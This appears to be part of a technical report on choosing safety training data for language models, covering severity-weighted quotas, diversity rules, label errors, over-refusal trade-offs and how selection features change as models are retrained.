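| Average conflict with the task, chosen once | 84.5 |
| Closest to the task gradient, refreshed | 83.9 |
| High loss and conflict, refreshed (DualSelect) | 88.0 |

Choosing data by conflict alone raised the score by 3.7 points over random choice, slightly more than choosing by closeness. Combining conflict with loss and refreshing the selection added another 3.5 points. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time after DualSelect and 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. False refusals rose by only 1.1 points, and training took 1.34 times as long.

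DualSelect also provides some evidence that safety gradients don't collapse completely. The mix of harm categories it selected changed with the task data. If every safety example had the same gradient, the conflict term would be equal for all of them and couldn't cause this change. However, the pool consisted of safe responses from HH-RLHF, which may vary more than stock refusals.

The score ranks examples one at a time, so it can select many examples of nearly the same conflict. It also doesn't account for severity. If a developer fine-tunes on financial advice, examples about fraud might conflict strongly with the task and examples about nerve agents hardly at all. DualSelect could fill the safety budget with fraud and include nothing about nerve agents. That omission may be reasonable if the model already reliably refuses requests about nerve agents, but its loss on a stock refusal doesn't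 show whether it would refuse a disguised version of the request.

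## Reserving room for severe harms

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 items in a pool concern one severe harm, and the budget is 500 items. A random sample of 500 contains one of the 20 on average. The sample has a 95% chance of missing any given item, so the chance that it misses all 20 is about $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one, the developer would have to draw about 1,390 items.

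Selecting for diversity doesn't reliably fix this, because no representation described so far includes severity unless the developer adds it. K-center favours the 20 items only if they lie far from everything else. Even if some direction in the hidden states did track severity, a diversity rule would spread its selections along that direction rather than concentrate them at the severe end. A developer who wants severe harms in the data therefore has to grade severity separately and use the grades in the selection.

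### Grading severity

Ji and colleagues grade the unsafe question-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF on three levels. They drew on film, television and video-game ratings, emergency management guidance, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example from cybercrime | Share of unsafe pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small social effect, no law broken | Simple personal measures | Online pranks | 13.5% |
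| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death | A government or professional agency | Hacking a small business's servers | 72.5% |
| Severe | Groups affected, with mass casualties or large economic or environmental damage | National or international resources | Hacking vital national infrastructure | 14% |

These shares don't show how common severe requests are in real use. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and Ji and colleagues asked them for three prompts at a time in each category, ranging from minor to severe.

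Other scales put the boundaries elsewhere. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of requests that combine images and text, has GPT-4o score severity from 0 to 10, with 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic consequences. A plan to poison one person would fall in that top band but would normally count as moderate in PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer who reserves places for "severe" items would therefore protect different requests depending on the scale.

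The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators start from a label and explanation written by GPT-4 and can correct them. GPT-4 then checks 20% of each batch, and at least 80% of the checked labels have to pass. Human inspectors check a further 10% and require 85% to pass, and researchers check a final sample. Agreement between any two of the groups, including GPT-4, ranges from 82.3% to 88.2%.

Ji and colleagues don't report agreement on severity separately, and we expect it to be less impressive than these figures suggest. Two people who graded unsafe pairs at random, in the proportions in the table, would agree 56% of the time. The annotators also saw GPT-4's label first, so their agreement with it isn't independent. Some of the written examples conflict with the definitions. Minor harm is supposed to break no law, but the examples include minor extortion online, and the annotation guide grades advice to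 beat a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor.

PKU-SafeRLHF assigns its severity grades, like its category labels, to the question and answer together, so a request for a nerve agent followed by a refusal has no severity level. A developer with unlabelled prompts needs to grade the harm that a full answer could cause. *MME-Safety* comes closer to this because it grades the intent behind a request, even when that intent is well hidden. It scores a plain version of each request and copies the score to the disguised versions. This saves money and keeps a disguise from lowering the grade, but any error in the first score is copied too.

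### Category, probability and difficulty

Severity differs from harm category because one category can span the whole severity scale. In PKU-SafeRLHF, privacy violation ranges from accidentally revealing a friend's phone number to leaking millions of health records. The scale has no severe copyright violation and no minor human trafficking, so crossing the 19 categories with the three severity levels gives 55 usable cells, or about nine items per cell with a budget of 500.

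Severity also differs from probability. A request may describe a catastrophe that the user has no means of causing, or a modest fraud that would probably succeed. Multiplying severity by probability gives expected harm, which is a reasonable basis for weights, but the developer should store the two numbers separately. The probability changes as models become more capable, while the damage from a nerve agent attack doesn't. Once a score combines severity with something else, it is hard to recover the severity. For example, the safety score that Yuan and colleagues use in training is 0 for a violation either severe or definite, so a clear violation involving a mild harm can score the same as a catastrophic one.

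Refusal difficulty differs from severity, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to identify items that need attention. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, samples safety prompts by difficulty, which it defines as one minus the model's current reward. Suppose a model's reward is 0.95 on an open request for a nerve agent and 0.40 on a disguised request for insults. The difficulties are 0.05 and 0.60, so sampling in proportion to difficulty would pick the request for insults 12 times as often.

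Severe requests may even tend to be easier to refuse. *ManagerBench* (2025) tested how models choose between an operational goal and avoiding harm, and found that they avoided harm more often when people rated it as more severe. Many models still did poorly on the high-harm scenarios, so a developer can't assume that a model will already handle severe cases well. But if the pattern also holds for refusals, sampling by difficulty alone would tend to leave severe harms out.

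### Quotas with a diversity rule

The simplest way to include severity is a quota. Let $U_h$ be the pool items at severity level $h$, and $n_h$ the number of places reserved for them, with the quotas adding up to the budget $B$. The developer can run a diversity rule separately at each level:

$$S = \bigcup_h S_h, \qquad S_h = \arg\max_{T \subseteq U_h,\; |T| = n_h} F(T)$$

where $F$ is a score such as facility location or the log-determinant. With a quota of 20, the selection in the opening example would include all 20 severe items. However, the rule never compares items from different levels, so it can select a severe request and a moderate one with nearly the same wording. That may be useful if the two require different responses, and wasteful otherwise.

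Alternatively, the developer can maximise one score over the whole selection while respecting the quotas:

$$\max_{S \subseteq U} F(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S \cap U_h| \le n_h \text{ for every } h$$

A set of limits like this is called a *partition matroid*. At each step, the greedy rule adds the item with the largest gain from any level that still has places. The resulting set scores at least half the best possible score if $F$ is zero for the empty set, $F$ never falls when an item is added, and an item's gain never increases as the set grows. Facility location with non-negative similarities meets all three conditions.

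The proof is short. Let $S$ be the greedy selection and $O$ the best one, both with full quotas. Match every item in $O$ with one in $S$ at the same level, and match items that appear in both with themselves. When greedy picked an item, its match was still available, so the pick gained at least as much as the match would have gained then, and therefore at least as much as the match would gain if added to the finished set. Summing over all the pairs gives

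$$F(S) \;\ge\; F(S \cup O) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(O) - F(S)$$

and so $F(S) \ge F(O)/2$. Without quotas, when only the total is limited, the standard guarantee for greedy selection is better, at $1 - 1/e$ or about 63%. A slower algorithm, continuous greedy, essentially achieves 63% with quotas too.

Greedy selection can lose half the score. Suppose there is one place for an ordinary item and one for a severe item. One ordinary item covers fraud, another covers weapons, and the only severe item also covers weapons. If greedy selection breaks the tie by taking the ordinary weapons item first, the severe item adds nothing, and the selection covers one topic when it could have covered two. Filling the severe quota first avoids this, and the guarantee still holds because the proof only compares items within a level.

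For the log-determinant, the guarantee applies to a shifted version of the score, $\log\det(I + L_S/\varepsilon)$, which ranks sets of equal size in the same order as $\log\det(L_S + \varepsilon I)$. But a set that scores half the maximum can be a poor one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a budget of 500, a set containing 250 unrelated items twice each scores 57% of what 500 unrelated items would. The proof doesn't cover k-center, whose score is the largest distance from any item to its nearest selected item, or the Vendi Score, which can fall when an item is added.

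A developer who wants at least 20 severe items, with no upper limit, can cap only the items below the severe level. If the budget is 500 items and the cap is 480, at least 20 must be severe, and the diversity score determines whether any more are.

### Severity weights in the kernel

Weights influence the selection without fixing any numbers. In the log-determinant kernel $L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}$, the developer can set $q_i = w_i^b$, where $w_i$ is a severity weight and the exponent $b$ controls how strongly it counts. (SPARD's relevance weight has the same form.) Leaving out $\varepsilon$, suppose the new item has similarity $s$ to one selected item and none to the rest. Adding it changes the log-determinant by

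$$2b \ln w_i + \ln(1 - s^2)$$

The first term increases with severity and the second decreases with similarity. An ordinary item with weight 1 and no similarity to any selected item gains 0. A severe item with weight 3 and a similarity of 0.95 to a selected item gains $2b \ln 3 - 2.33$.

| Exponent $b$ | Gain of the severe near-copy | Similarity at which a severe item ties with a fresh ordinary one |
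| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1.23 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0.99 |

The severe near-copy scores slightly lower than the fresh item at $b = 1$ and clearly higher at $b = 1.5$. Even at $b = 1$ the near-copy soon goes in, because once every remaining ordinary item has a similarity above 0.35 to something in the set, adding any of them gains less than −0.13.

The rule may also select more than one near-copy. Suppose all 20 severe items have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. After the first is selected, the part of the second that the set doesn't span is 0.0975. For the third it is 0.074, and for later ones it falls toward 0.05 but stays above it. At $b = 1.5$ the weight multiplies this part by 27, so the factor for a severe item is always more than $27 \times 0.05 = 1.35$, compared with 1 for a fresh ordinary item. The rule would therefore select all 20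 near-copies before any ordinary item, however new.

Weights can fill the budget with near-duplicates, and quotas guarantee the number of severe examples but not their variety. If the severe level consists of 20 rewordings of one request, a quota of 20 takes them all, whatever selection rule the developer uses within the level. A reasonable compromise is to set the number of examples with quotas, leave severity out of the kernel, and remove near-duplicates from the severe level before filling its quota.

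Facility location allows a safer kind of weight, because the developer can attach it to the pool items that need covering:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in U} w_i \max_{j \in S} s(i,j)$$

In the earlier facility location example, a prompt about a rare harm had a gain of 10, so the method picked a fraud prompt with a gain of 20 instead. A weight of 3 raises the rare-harm prompt's gain to 30, so the method picks it first. A second prompt on the same harm then gains nothing, because the first already covers the whole group. The weight therefore ensures that the selection includes the harm, but it may leave the developer with only one example.

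### Smaller radii for severe items

Covering rules can apply a stricter standard to severe items. If $r_h$ is the radius for severity level $h$, the selection has to satisfy

$$\min_{j \in S} d(i, j) \le r_{h(i)} \quad \text{for every } i \in U$$

where $h(i)$ is the level of item $i$. In the toy example for sentence embeddings, a harmless question about phishing covered a dangerous one 0.1 away. With a radius of 0.05 for severe items, the harmless question no longer covers the dangerous one, so the developer has to select that request or something very close to it.

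Reducing the radius for the whole pool can require hundreds of times as many items. Reducing it only for severe items adds few items because severe ones are rare. The opening example has 20 severe items, so this method would add at most 20.

The developer fixes the radii and repeatedly selects the most severe item that isn't yet covered. If $d$ is a metric, the selection is never larger than the smallest set that would cover the pool with all the radii halved. Suppose one item $c$ covered two selected items $i$ and $i'$ at half their radii. The distance between them would be at most $(r_{h(i)} + r_{h(i')})/2$. The item selected later is no more severe, so its radius is at least as large as the other's, and therefore at least as large as this distance. It would already have been covered, so it wouldn't have been selected. Each selected item therefore needs a different item to cover it at the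 halved radii.

Smaller radii guarantee that every severe item is close to a selected example, but they don't guarantee how many severe items are selected. If the 20 severe items lie within 0.05 of each other, selecting one is enough to cover them all. The radii also depend on the encoder's scale, so a developer who changes encoders has to set them again. A harmless item can also cover a severe one if the encoder puts them close enough together. Requiring the covering item to have the same severity level would prevent that.

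### Allocation by variability

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for dividing a sample among groups, named after Jerzy Neyman. If group $h$ has $N_h$ items and some measured quantity varies within it with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the sample sizes that give the most precise estimate of the pool's average are

$$n_h = B\,\frac{N_h \sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k \sigma_k}$$

The formula gives more places to large groups and to varied ones, because a few draws describe a uniform group well enough.

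Allocating places in proportion to $N_h \sigma_h$ does little for rare harms by itself. If the 20 severe items vary twice as much as the other 9,980, they get $500 \times 40 / 10{,}020$, or about two places instead of one. The developer can multiply $N_h \sigma_h$ by a severity weight, but reserving places for all 20 requires a weight of about 10.

The choice of quantity can also lead to a bad allocation for training. Suppose the developer records whether the model gives an unsafe answer. If it does so with probability $p$, then $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when the model fails half the time and 0 when it always fails. Neyman's formula would therefore give no places to a harm that the model always gets wrong. This makes sense for estimating a failure rate, since one draw would be enough, but in training such a harm should get many places.

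We think the spread of a group's vectors around their average is a better choice of $\sigma_h$ for selecting training data. A level that covers many different schemes would then get more places than one that mostly repeats a single scheme. The developer would still need to set a minimum number of places for each severe harm. The spread would also depend on the representation.

### Unfilled quotas and wrong labels

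Twenty items can't fill a quota of 50. The developer can give the other 30 places to other levels, but if the quota reflected a real need, that need remains unmet. Including each item two or three times fills the quota without adding variety, and has much the same effect as giving those items a larger weight in the loss.

Newly written requests are better if someone checks them. Ji and colleagues had a language model write prompts from definitions of the severity levels, safety rules to violate, and examples chosen from a set of 30 per category. A model then added a plausible background to each prompt, such as a factory owner's complaint about the cost of treating waste water. A developer could use the same method to write only severe requests. The requested severity can't serve as the label, though, because only 14% of the unsafe prompt-answer pairs were graded severe, even though most prompts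 came from a process meant to make one in three severe. The answers also count towards the grade, which may explain part of this gap.

Labelling errors can fill a severity quota with the wrong items, as they can for a rare harm category. Ji and colleagues' classifier found 64% of the severe cases and wrongly labelled 2.65% of the other items as severe. At those rates, in a pool of 10,000 items with 20 severe ones, it would correctly label about 13 items as severe and wrongly label about 264. A quota of 20 drawn at random from these 277 items would contain 0.9 severe items on average, slightly fewer than the 1 expected in a random draw of 500 from the whole pool.

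The real result would probably be better, because the classifier's test data contained many moderate harms that are easy to mistake for severe ones. A low threshold for the severe label still makes sense if people check the items it flags. They can read a mild item flagged by mistake in a few seconds, but a severe item left off the list loses its protection.

Label errors affect the other methods differently. With a weighted kernel, a garbled text wrongly labeled severe is selected almost immediately because it is both unusual and heavily weighted. With smaller radii, each isolated item wrongly labeled severe can force an extra selection, and 264 such items could take up more than half of a budget of 500.

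### Too many refusals

Reserving room for severe harms changes the balance between refusals and answers on the same subject. Suppose the pool contains 200 harmless chemistry questions and 20 severe requests about chemical weapons. A random draw of 500 includes about ten harmless chemistry questions and one severe request. If the developer takes all 20 severe requests and fills the other 480 places at random, the sample still has about ten harmless chemistry questions. Refusals now outnumber answers two to one in chemistry, where they used to be rare, so the model may learn to refuse chemistry questions in general.

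*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that stronger safety optimisation can make models refuse harmless prompts. Its solution is a reinforcement learning reward that prioritises safety on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward combines safety, usefulness and honesty, and takes a minimum so that a safe but useless response can't score well. A penalty on harmless prompts also limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

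A developer can also reserve places for harmless counterparts. In the example, 20 severe requests and 20 harmless chemistry questions would take 40 places, or 8% of the budget. The results of López-Ávila and colleagues suggest that this would help, although they didn't vary severity.

### Who decides what counts as severe

The quotas and weights express a judgement about which harms matter most, and the severity scale already contains part of it. PKU-SafeRLHF grades inciting and organising regional independence as severe, alongside espionage and terrorist attacks on national leaders. Many people would object to this grading, and a developer who adopted the labels without reading the definitions would build it into the training data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that regional differences in sensitivity affect how models interpret preferences and that their dataset may have cultural biases.

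We think the people responsible for a developer's safety policy should set the quotas, with advice from experts on each severe harm. Quotas are the easiest of these settings to debate, because people can understand "twenty of 500 places for chemical weapons" without knowing what a determinant is. The effect of a weight is harder to judge. For example, a weight of 3 with an exponent of 1.5 multiplies the determinant by 27 for every severe item. If a developer uses weights, the report to whoever approves them should include the resulting number of items at each level and a sample of the items.

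### Has anyone tested it?

We found no study that selects safety data by severity and measures the effect. Ji and colleagues had severity labels but used them for their moderation classifier. For reinforcement learning, they used a cost model trained on comparisons and a label for whether each response was harmful.

The closest test of quotas is in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which adds safety examples during fine-tuning and compares a random sample with one structured to cover different harm categories. Lower scores in the table are better.

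| Safety examples | Random, harmfulness score | Structured, harmfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Without any safety examples the score was 2.37, so most of the improvement came from having safety data at all. Structured sampling helped most in absolute terms at the smallest budget, as we would expect if random draws often miss a category. On SALAD-Bench, a separate test, the attack success rate with 150 examples was 23.4% after structured sampling and 27.4% after random sampling. The reported spread was also smaller, at 1.1 points instead of 3.7, which fewer unlucky draws could also explain. These scores are averages, so they don't show how either method affected the rarest or most severe harms.

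*DataRx* (2026) also found that mixing in random safety data during fine-tuning gave highly inconsistent results. It concludes that the choice of safety examples matters more than whether to include any. This supports careful selection in general, but the paper doesn't test severity.

Other work adjusts the training and leaves the selection alone. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, start from the observation that a model can look safe on average and still be relatively unsafe on a few categories. They give each harm category its own safety margin, which tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once it improves. A simple way to add a margin $\Delta_c$ for category $c$ to the DPO loss is

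$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)) - \Delta_c\big)$$

A margin of 2 raises a gradient weight of about 0.02 to 0.12, so the pair keeps contributing to training for longer. Earlier work used one margin for every category. *BSO* (2026) describes one such method, SafeDPO, which first swaps the labels of any pair whose preferred response is unsafe and whose rejected response is safe. It then applies its margin only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

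Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness on two models compared with six other preference-learning methods. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. This is good evidence that treating categories separately can help the weak ones. But the margins depend on how often the model fails, regardless of severity. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of fraud requests and 1% of requests about weapons, fraud gets the tighter margin. A margin also can't make up for missing data, because a category with no selected pairs contributes no gradient.

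Such a method could account for severity by setting a different maximum failure rate for each category, for instance 5% for insults and 0.1% for weapons. Verifying a rate that low takes many test prompts. Even with no failures, about 3,000 are needed to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

Yuan and colleagues use severity in their safe-completion training, and they report that the remaining mistakes were less severe than those after refusal training. However, the two methods also reward helpful answers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading severity.

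That leaves all the combinations in this section untested on safety data: diversity inside severity quotas, one objective under quotas, severity weights in a kernel, smaller radii for severe items, and severity-weighted Neyman allocation. A useful experiment would fix the pool, representation and budget, and compare selection with and without a severity quota under both random sampling and a log-determinant rule. It would report the attack success rate at each severity level.

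The test set for such an experiment needs its own quotas. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts, including ten core prompts for each of 14 categories, and the models fully or partly complied 21% of the time. Ten prompts per category is enough for an overall comparison like theirs. But a model that answers one in ten dangerous requests about weapons would still have a 35% chance of refusing all ten weapons prompts and passing the test.

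## What happens to the measurements as the model is retrained

Safety training usually runs in rounds. The developer selects data, has people label it, trains the model, tests it, and selects again, often from a pool that includes prompts that drew unsafe responses from the last version. Each round changes the model, which changes any measurement that depends on its activations or gradients. Two prompts that were far apart in the first round may be close together in the second, even though their text is the same.

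### What changes between rounds

| Representation | Effect of another training round | What the developer has to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm category or severity level of the prompt | None, with the same classifier | Label new items |
| Sentence embedding of the prompt | None, with the same encoder | Embed new items |
| Embedding of the model's own response | The model writes different responses | Sample and embed the responses again |
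| Hidden state or preference direction | The same text produces different activations | Run a forward pass for every text |
| SAE features of the model's hidden states | The activations shift, so the old features may fit them less well | Run the forward passes again, and perhaps train a new SAE |
| Gradient feature | The activations and the errors both change | Run a forward and a backward pass for every item |

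Measurements can change even when the representation is fixed, because the pool changes. Suppose 500 selected items have a covering radius of 0.3. Testers then add 200 prompts that hide requests in code, and the farthest is 0.6 from its nearest selected item, so the radius doubles. The developer knows that the new prompts caused the increase because the encoder stayed the same. If the distances were measured in the model's hidden states instead, retraining could also have caused it.

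Even if the developer keeps the same SAE, it can lose a rare feature between rounds. In the earlier phishing example, the rare "working attack" feature is the weakest of request B's three active features, so TopK keeps it with $k = 3$. If safety training adds a stronger refusal feature, TopK drops the rare one. Training a new SAE may not recover that feature, since SAEs from different runs often learn different features.

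### Why gradients go out of date

A gradient feature predicts the effect of a small step from the parameters at which the developer computed it. If training moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the gradient of item $z$ becomes approximately

$$\nabla\ell(z;\theta+\Delta) \approx \nabla\ell(z;\theta) + H_z\Delta$$

where $H_z$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A stored feature leaves out the second term, which grows as the model moves.

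Suppose the loss on one item along some direction is $2(u - 0.5)^2$, and the model starts at $u = 0$, where the slope is −2. The first-order approximation predicts that a step of 0.1 will lower the loss by 0.20, and the true reduction is 0.18. For a step of 1 it predicts a reduction of 2, but the loss doesn't change. The slope there is +2, so the gradient stored at $u = 0$ now has the wrong sign. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues more generally that one example's influence on another depends on the current state of the model.

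Retraining also changes which items look alike. In the toy model from the section on gradients, requests for insults and for a nerve agent had identical error vectors. Suppose that after a round of training the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.97 for both requests. It gives 0.028 to "Sure" for the insults and to "Nerve" for the nerve agent, and 0.001 to each remaining word. The cosine between the error vectors falls from 1.00 to 0.57, so the two requests now look quite different. But the vectors are 1/28 as long as before, so the model has little left to learn from either refusal.

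### Learned pairs that still count as diverse

The same problem occurs in DPO. Let $m = \beta(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l))$ be the margin by which the model has learned to favour the preferred response. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the pair's gradient.

| Margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

Suppose a developer selects 100 fraud pairs with a margin of 4 and 10 weapons pairs with a margin of 0, and all 110 gradients are perpendicular to each other. After normalization, the set has a Vendi Score of 110, the highest possible. But the fraud pairs have a total weight of 1.8 and the weapons pairs 5, so fraud provides only about 26% of the weight despite making up 91% of the pairs.

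The developer can restore the weight by using it as the item score $q_i$ in the log-determinant kernel. A pair with a margin of 4 then adds 6.65 less to the log-determinant than an equally novel pair with a margin of 0, whereas a similarity of 0.95 to a selected item reduces the addition by only 2.33. The rule would therefore select near-copies of an unlearned pair before new pairs from a learned category, so a smaller exponent on the weight may work better.

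The margin also has two limitations as a measure of learning. First, its sign depends on the preference label, so an unlabelled pair with a margin of 4 in one direction would have a weight of 0.018 if people agree with the model and 0.982 if they disagree. Second, the margin is relative to the reference model. If the developer makes the latest model the new reference at the start of each round, every margin returns to 0 and every weight to 0.5, even for pairs the model has already learned. Measuring margins against the original reference avoids this, but a margin of 0 can then also mean that the original model already handled the pair well.

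The learning signal fades in supervised fine-tuning too. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a small update changes the probability of an aligned response, assuming that the way training examples affect each other stays fairly stable. At each point in a response, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model will finish with an aligned response. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, so a weak signal can mean either that the model nearly always gives an aligned response or that it almost never does.

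### When refusal training pulls hidden states together

Hidden states could lose diversity if the model learns to refuse many harms in the same way. Suppose each of ten harmful prompts has a hidden state made of two parts: a vector of length 1 for its own harm, perpendicular to the other nine, and a shared refusal component of length $a$. The cosine between any two states is

$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}$$

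| Length of the refusal component | Cosine | Vendi Score of the ten prompts | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.41 |

As the model is retrained, the Vendi Score falls sharply, even though the prompts are the same and the model still represents each harm separately. The Euclidean distances between the harmful prompts' states don't change, because the component the states share cancels when one is subtracted from another. A developer who uses cosine similarity can largely correct for the fall in the score by subtracting the average state of the harmful prompts in each round.

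We found no study that measures how much closer together refusal training moves harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would be strongest at the last marker before the model's response. Training may also shrink the parts of the representation that distinguish one harm from another, and subtracting an average can't restore them. A developer can check for this by comparing the Euclidean distances within a fixed set of prompts before and after each round of training.

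### How fast a selection changes

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*. They ranked 10,000 items, half maths problems and half general instructions, by closeness to a target task using gradient features from LESS, and selected the top 10%. They then tested how well features from an earlier checkpoint reproduced the selection at a later one, using an up-to-date gradient for the target.

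Rankings from features 40 training steps old had a rank correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with rankings from new features across seven settings. But the old features recovered only 78% to 90% of the items selected with new features. A random selection would recover about 10%. The table shows how this changed with the age of the features for one run of Qwen3 4B.

| Checkpoint of the features | Checkpoint of the selection | Recovered with old features | Recovered after recomputing 30% of features |
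| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 80 | 63% | 93% |
| 80 | 120 | 86% | 100% |
| 80 | 160 | 74% | 99% |
| 80 | 240 | 70% | 99% |
| 80 | 320 | 69% | 98% |

Features went out of date fastest early in training. Between steps 40 and 80, more than a third of the selection changed even though the rank correlation was still 0.91. Rank correlation is therefore a poor warning sign, because it is computed over the whole pool, while the selection depends on the items near the cut-off.

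The measurements would change somewhat between training runs even if only the random seed differed. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) trained a sentiment classifier with three random seeds and ranked the training items by how much each one influenced the model's prediction on that same item. The rankings from different seeds had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. This gives a rough idea of the noise between runs, but the task and the influence measure were different from those considered here.

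Su and colleagues recomputed features for the 30% of items with the highest old scores. This worked well for a plain ranking but less well when each source had its own quota. With the maths target, the partly refreshed selection missed 60 to 143 of the 1,000 items chosen by full recomputation, all general instructions. With a general-knowledge target, it missed 181 and 235 items, all maths problems. The source with the lower scores rarely got new features. Recomputing the top 30% within each source raised the share of fully recomputed selections recovered to between 92% and 100%.

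A refresh could underrepresent a rare harm in the same way if that harm's items have low scores, so we think developers should set aside part of any refresh for each severe harm.

The change in the selection affected the trained model less than might be expected. With source quotas, full recomputation gave 55.3% accuracy on the maths test and the partial refresh gave 51.0%, compared with 38.9% for random selection. The 4.3-point gap between full recomputation and the partial refresh is about the same as the standard deviation from retraining on the same items with different seeds, which was 4.25 points.

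We found no measurement of this kind on safety feedback data. Su and colleagues tested closeness to a target rather than diversity. Diversity rules could be less stable because each greedy choice changes the value of every later one. However, Du and colleagues found diversity rules less sensitive to the representation.

Evidence over longer periods comes from pretraining. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each example's gradient moved a model towards its final parameters. Literature was more influential early in training, while science and computing became more influential later. Several of these shifts happened later in smaller models, so a small proxy trained alongside the main model could be at a different stage of learning. We found no study that measures how well a proxy's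 rankings keep matching the main model's over several rounds.

### Recomputing gradients during fine-tuning

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recompute gradients throughout training. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension. For each batch, their method first drops items whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then computes the gradient norms of the remaining items with the current model and trains on the 20% of the batch closest to the median norm.

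The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over the stages of training and three seeds.

| Model | All task data, % | Random sample, % | Items near the median gradient norm, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The improvement over random sampling is large, but the results vary, with standard deviations of 5 to 23 points. Bach and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to differences between the training stages. The method increased training time from 14.4 to 21.6 minutes per epoch on Qwen2.5.

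These results don't show that recomputing the norms was necessary. In an earlier experiment on the general instructions alone, Bach and colleagues selected items using norms from the original model. On Qwen2.5, the attack success rate was 5.8% with items near the median and 12.7% with a random sample, so fixed norms helped too. They didn't compare fixed and recomputed norms over the whole sequence of tasks. They suggest storing gradient statistics between epochs to save time, but didn't test how this affects safety.

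The method also selects task data rather than safety feedback, and it partly measures format. In an audit of the general instructions, the items with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the items near the median.

### Ways to keep the measurements current

A developer has several options between rounds.

| Response | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
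| Recompute every round | One forward pass per text for hidden states, or the compute of about three per item for gradients | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Average over checkpoints | The same, multiplied by the number of checkpoints | Recent changes have little effect |
| Keep a fixed proxy | One computation per item, with no repeats | Doesn't reflect what the main model learns or forgets |
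| Refresh when a probe set changes | A small computation each round, plus an occasional full one | Misses changes outside the probe set |

Xia and colleagues' 48 GPU-hours for 270,000 items covered four checkpoints, or about 12 hours for each. Recomputing features at one checkpoint in each of five rounds would take 60 hours, and using four checkpoints each time would take 240. A fixed proxy of the same size would need 12 hours in total, plus the time for new items, and a smaller one would need less. (G-Vendi, for example, uses a small proxy without training it further.)

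Averaging over checkpoints comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which estimates influence from saved checkpoints because replaying every training step would be impractical. Averaging makes scores less dependent on any one model state but slower to respond to changes. If the model loses its ability to handle a harm just before the last of four equally weighted checkpoints, only a quarter of the average reflects the loss. Refreshing only part of the features reduces the computation needed for averaging. Su and colleagues recovered 99.9% of a four-checkpoint selection with 1.9 gradient computations per item instead of four.

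After each round, the developer recomputes the features of a probe set of perhaps 1,000 items and runs the selection rule on it twice, once with the old features and once with the new. If the two selections share less than, say, 80% of their items, the developer refreshes the whole pool. For a pool of 100,000, each check takes 1% of the compute of a full refresh. But if the pool has 20 severe items, a random probe set would contain 0.2 of them on average, so the developer should add all 20, along with their harmless counterparts.

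Su and colleagues check their partial refresh without computing extra gradients, using the rank correlation between the old and new scores of the recomputed items. This correlation was below 0.65 in all four intervals where the refresh recovered less than 95% of the selection. They discuss doing more computation when it falls below 0.75, but a suitable threshold for safety data could be different.

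Another option is to train a small model to predict which items are useful for training the main model. *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) did this for pretraining and updated the predictor every 10,000 steps. For a 410-million-parameter model, it used 28% more total compute than random selection, while LESS used 39 times as much as random selection.

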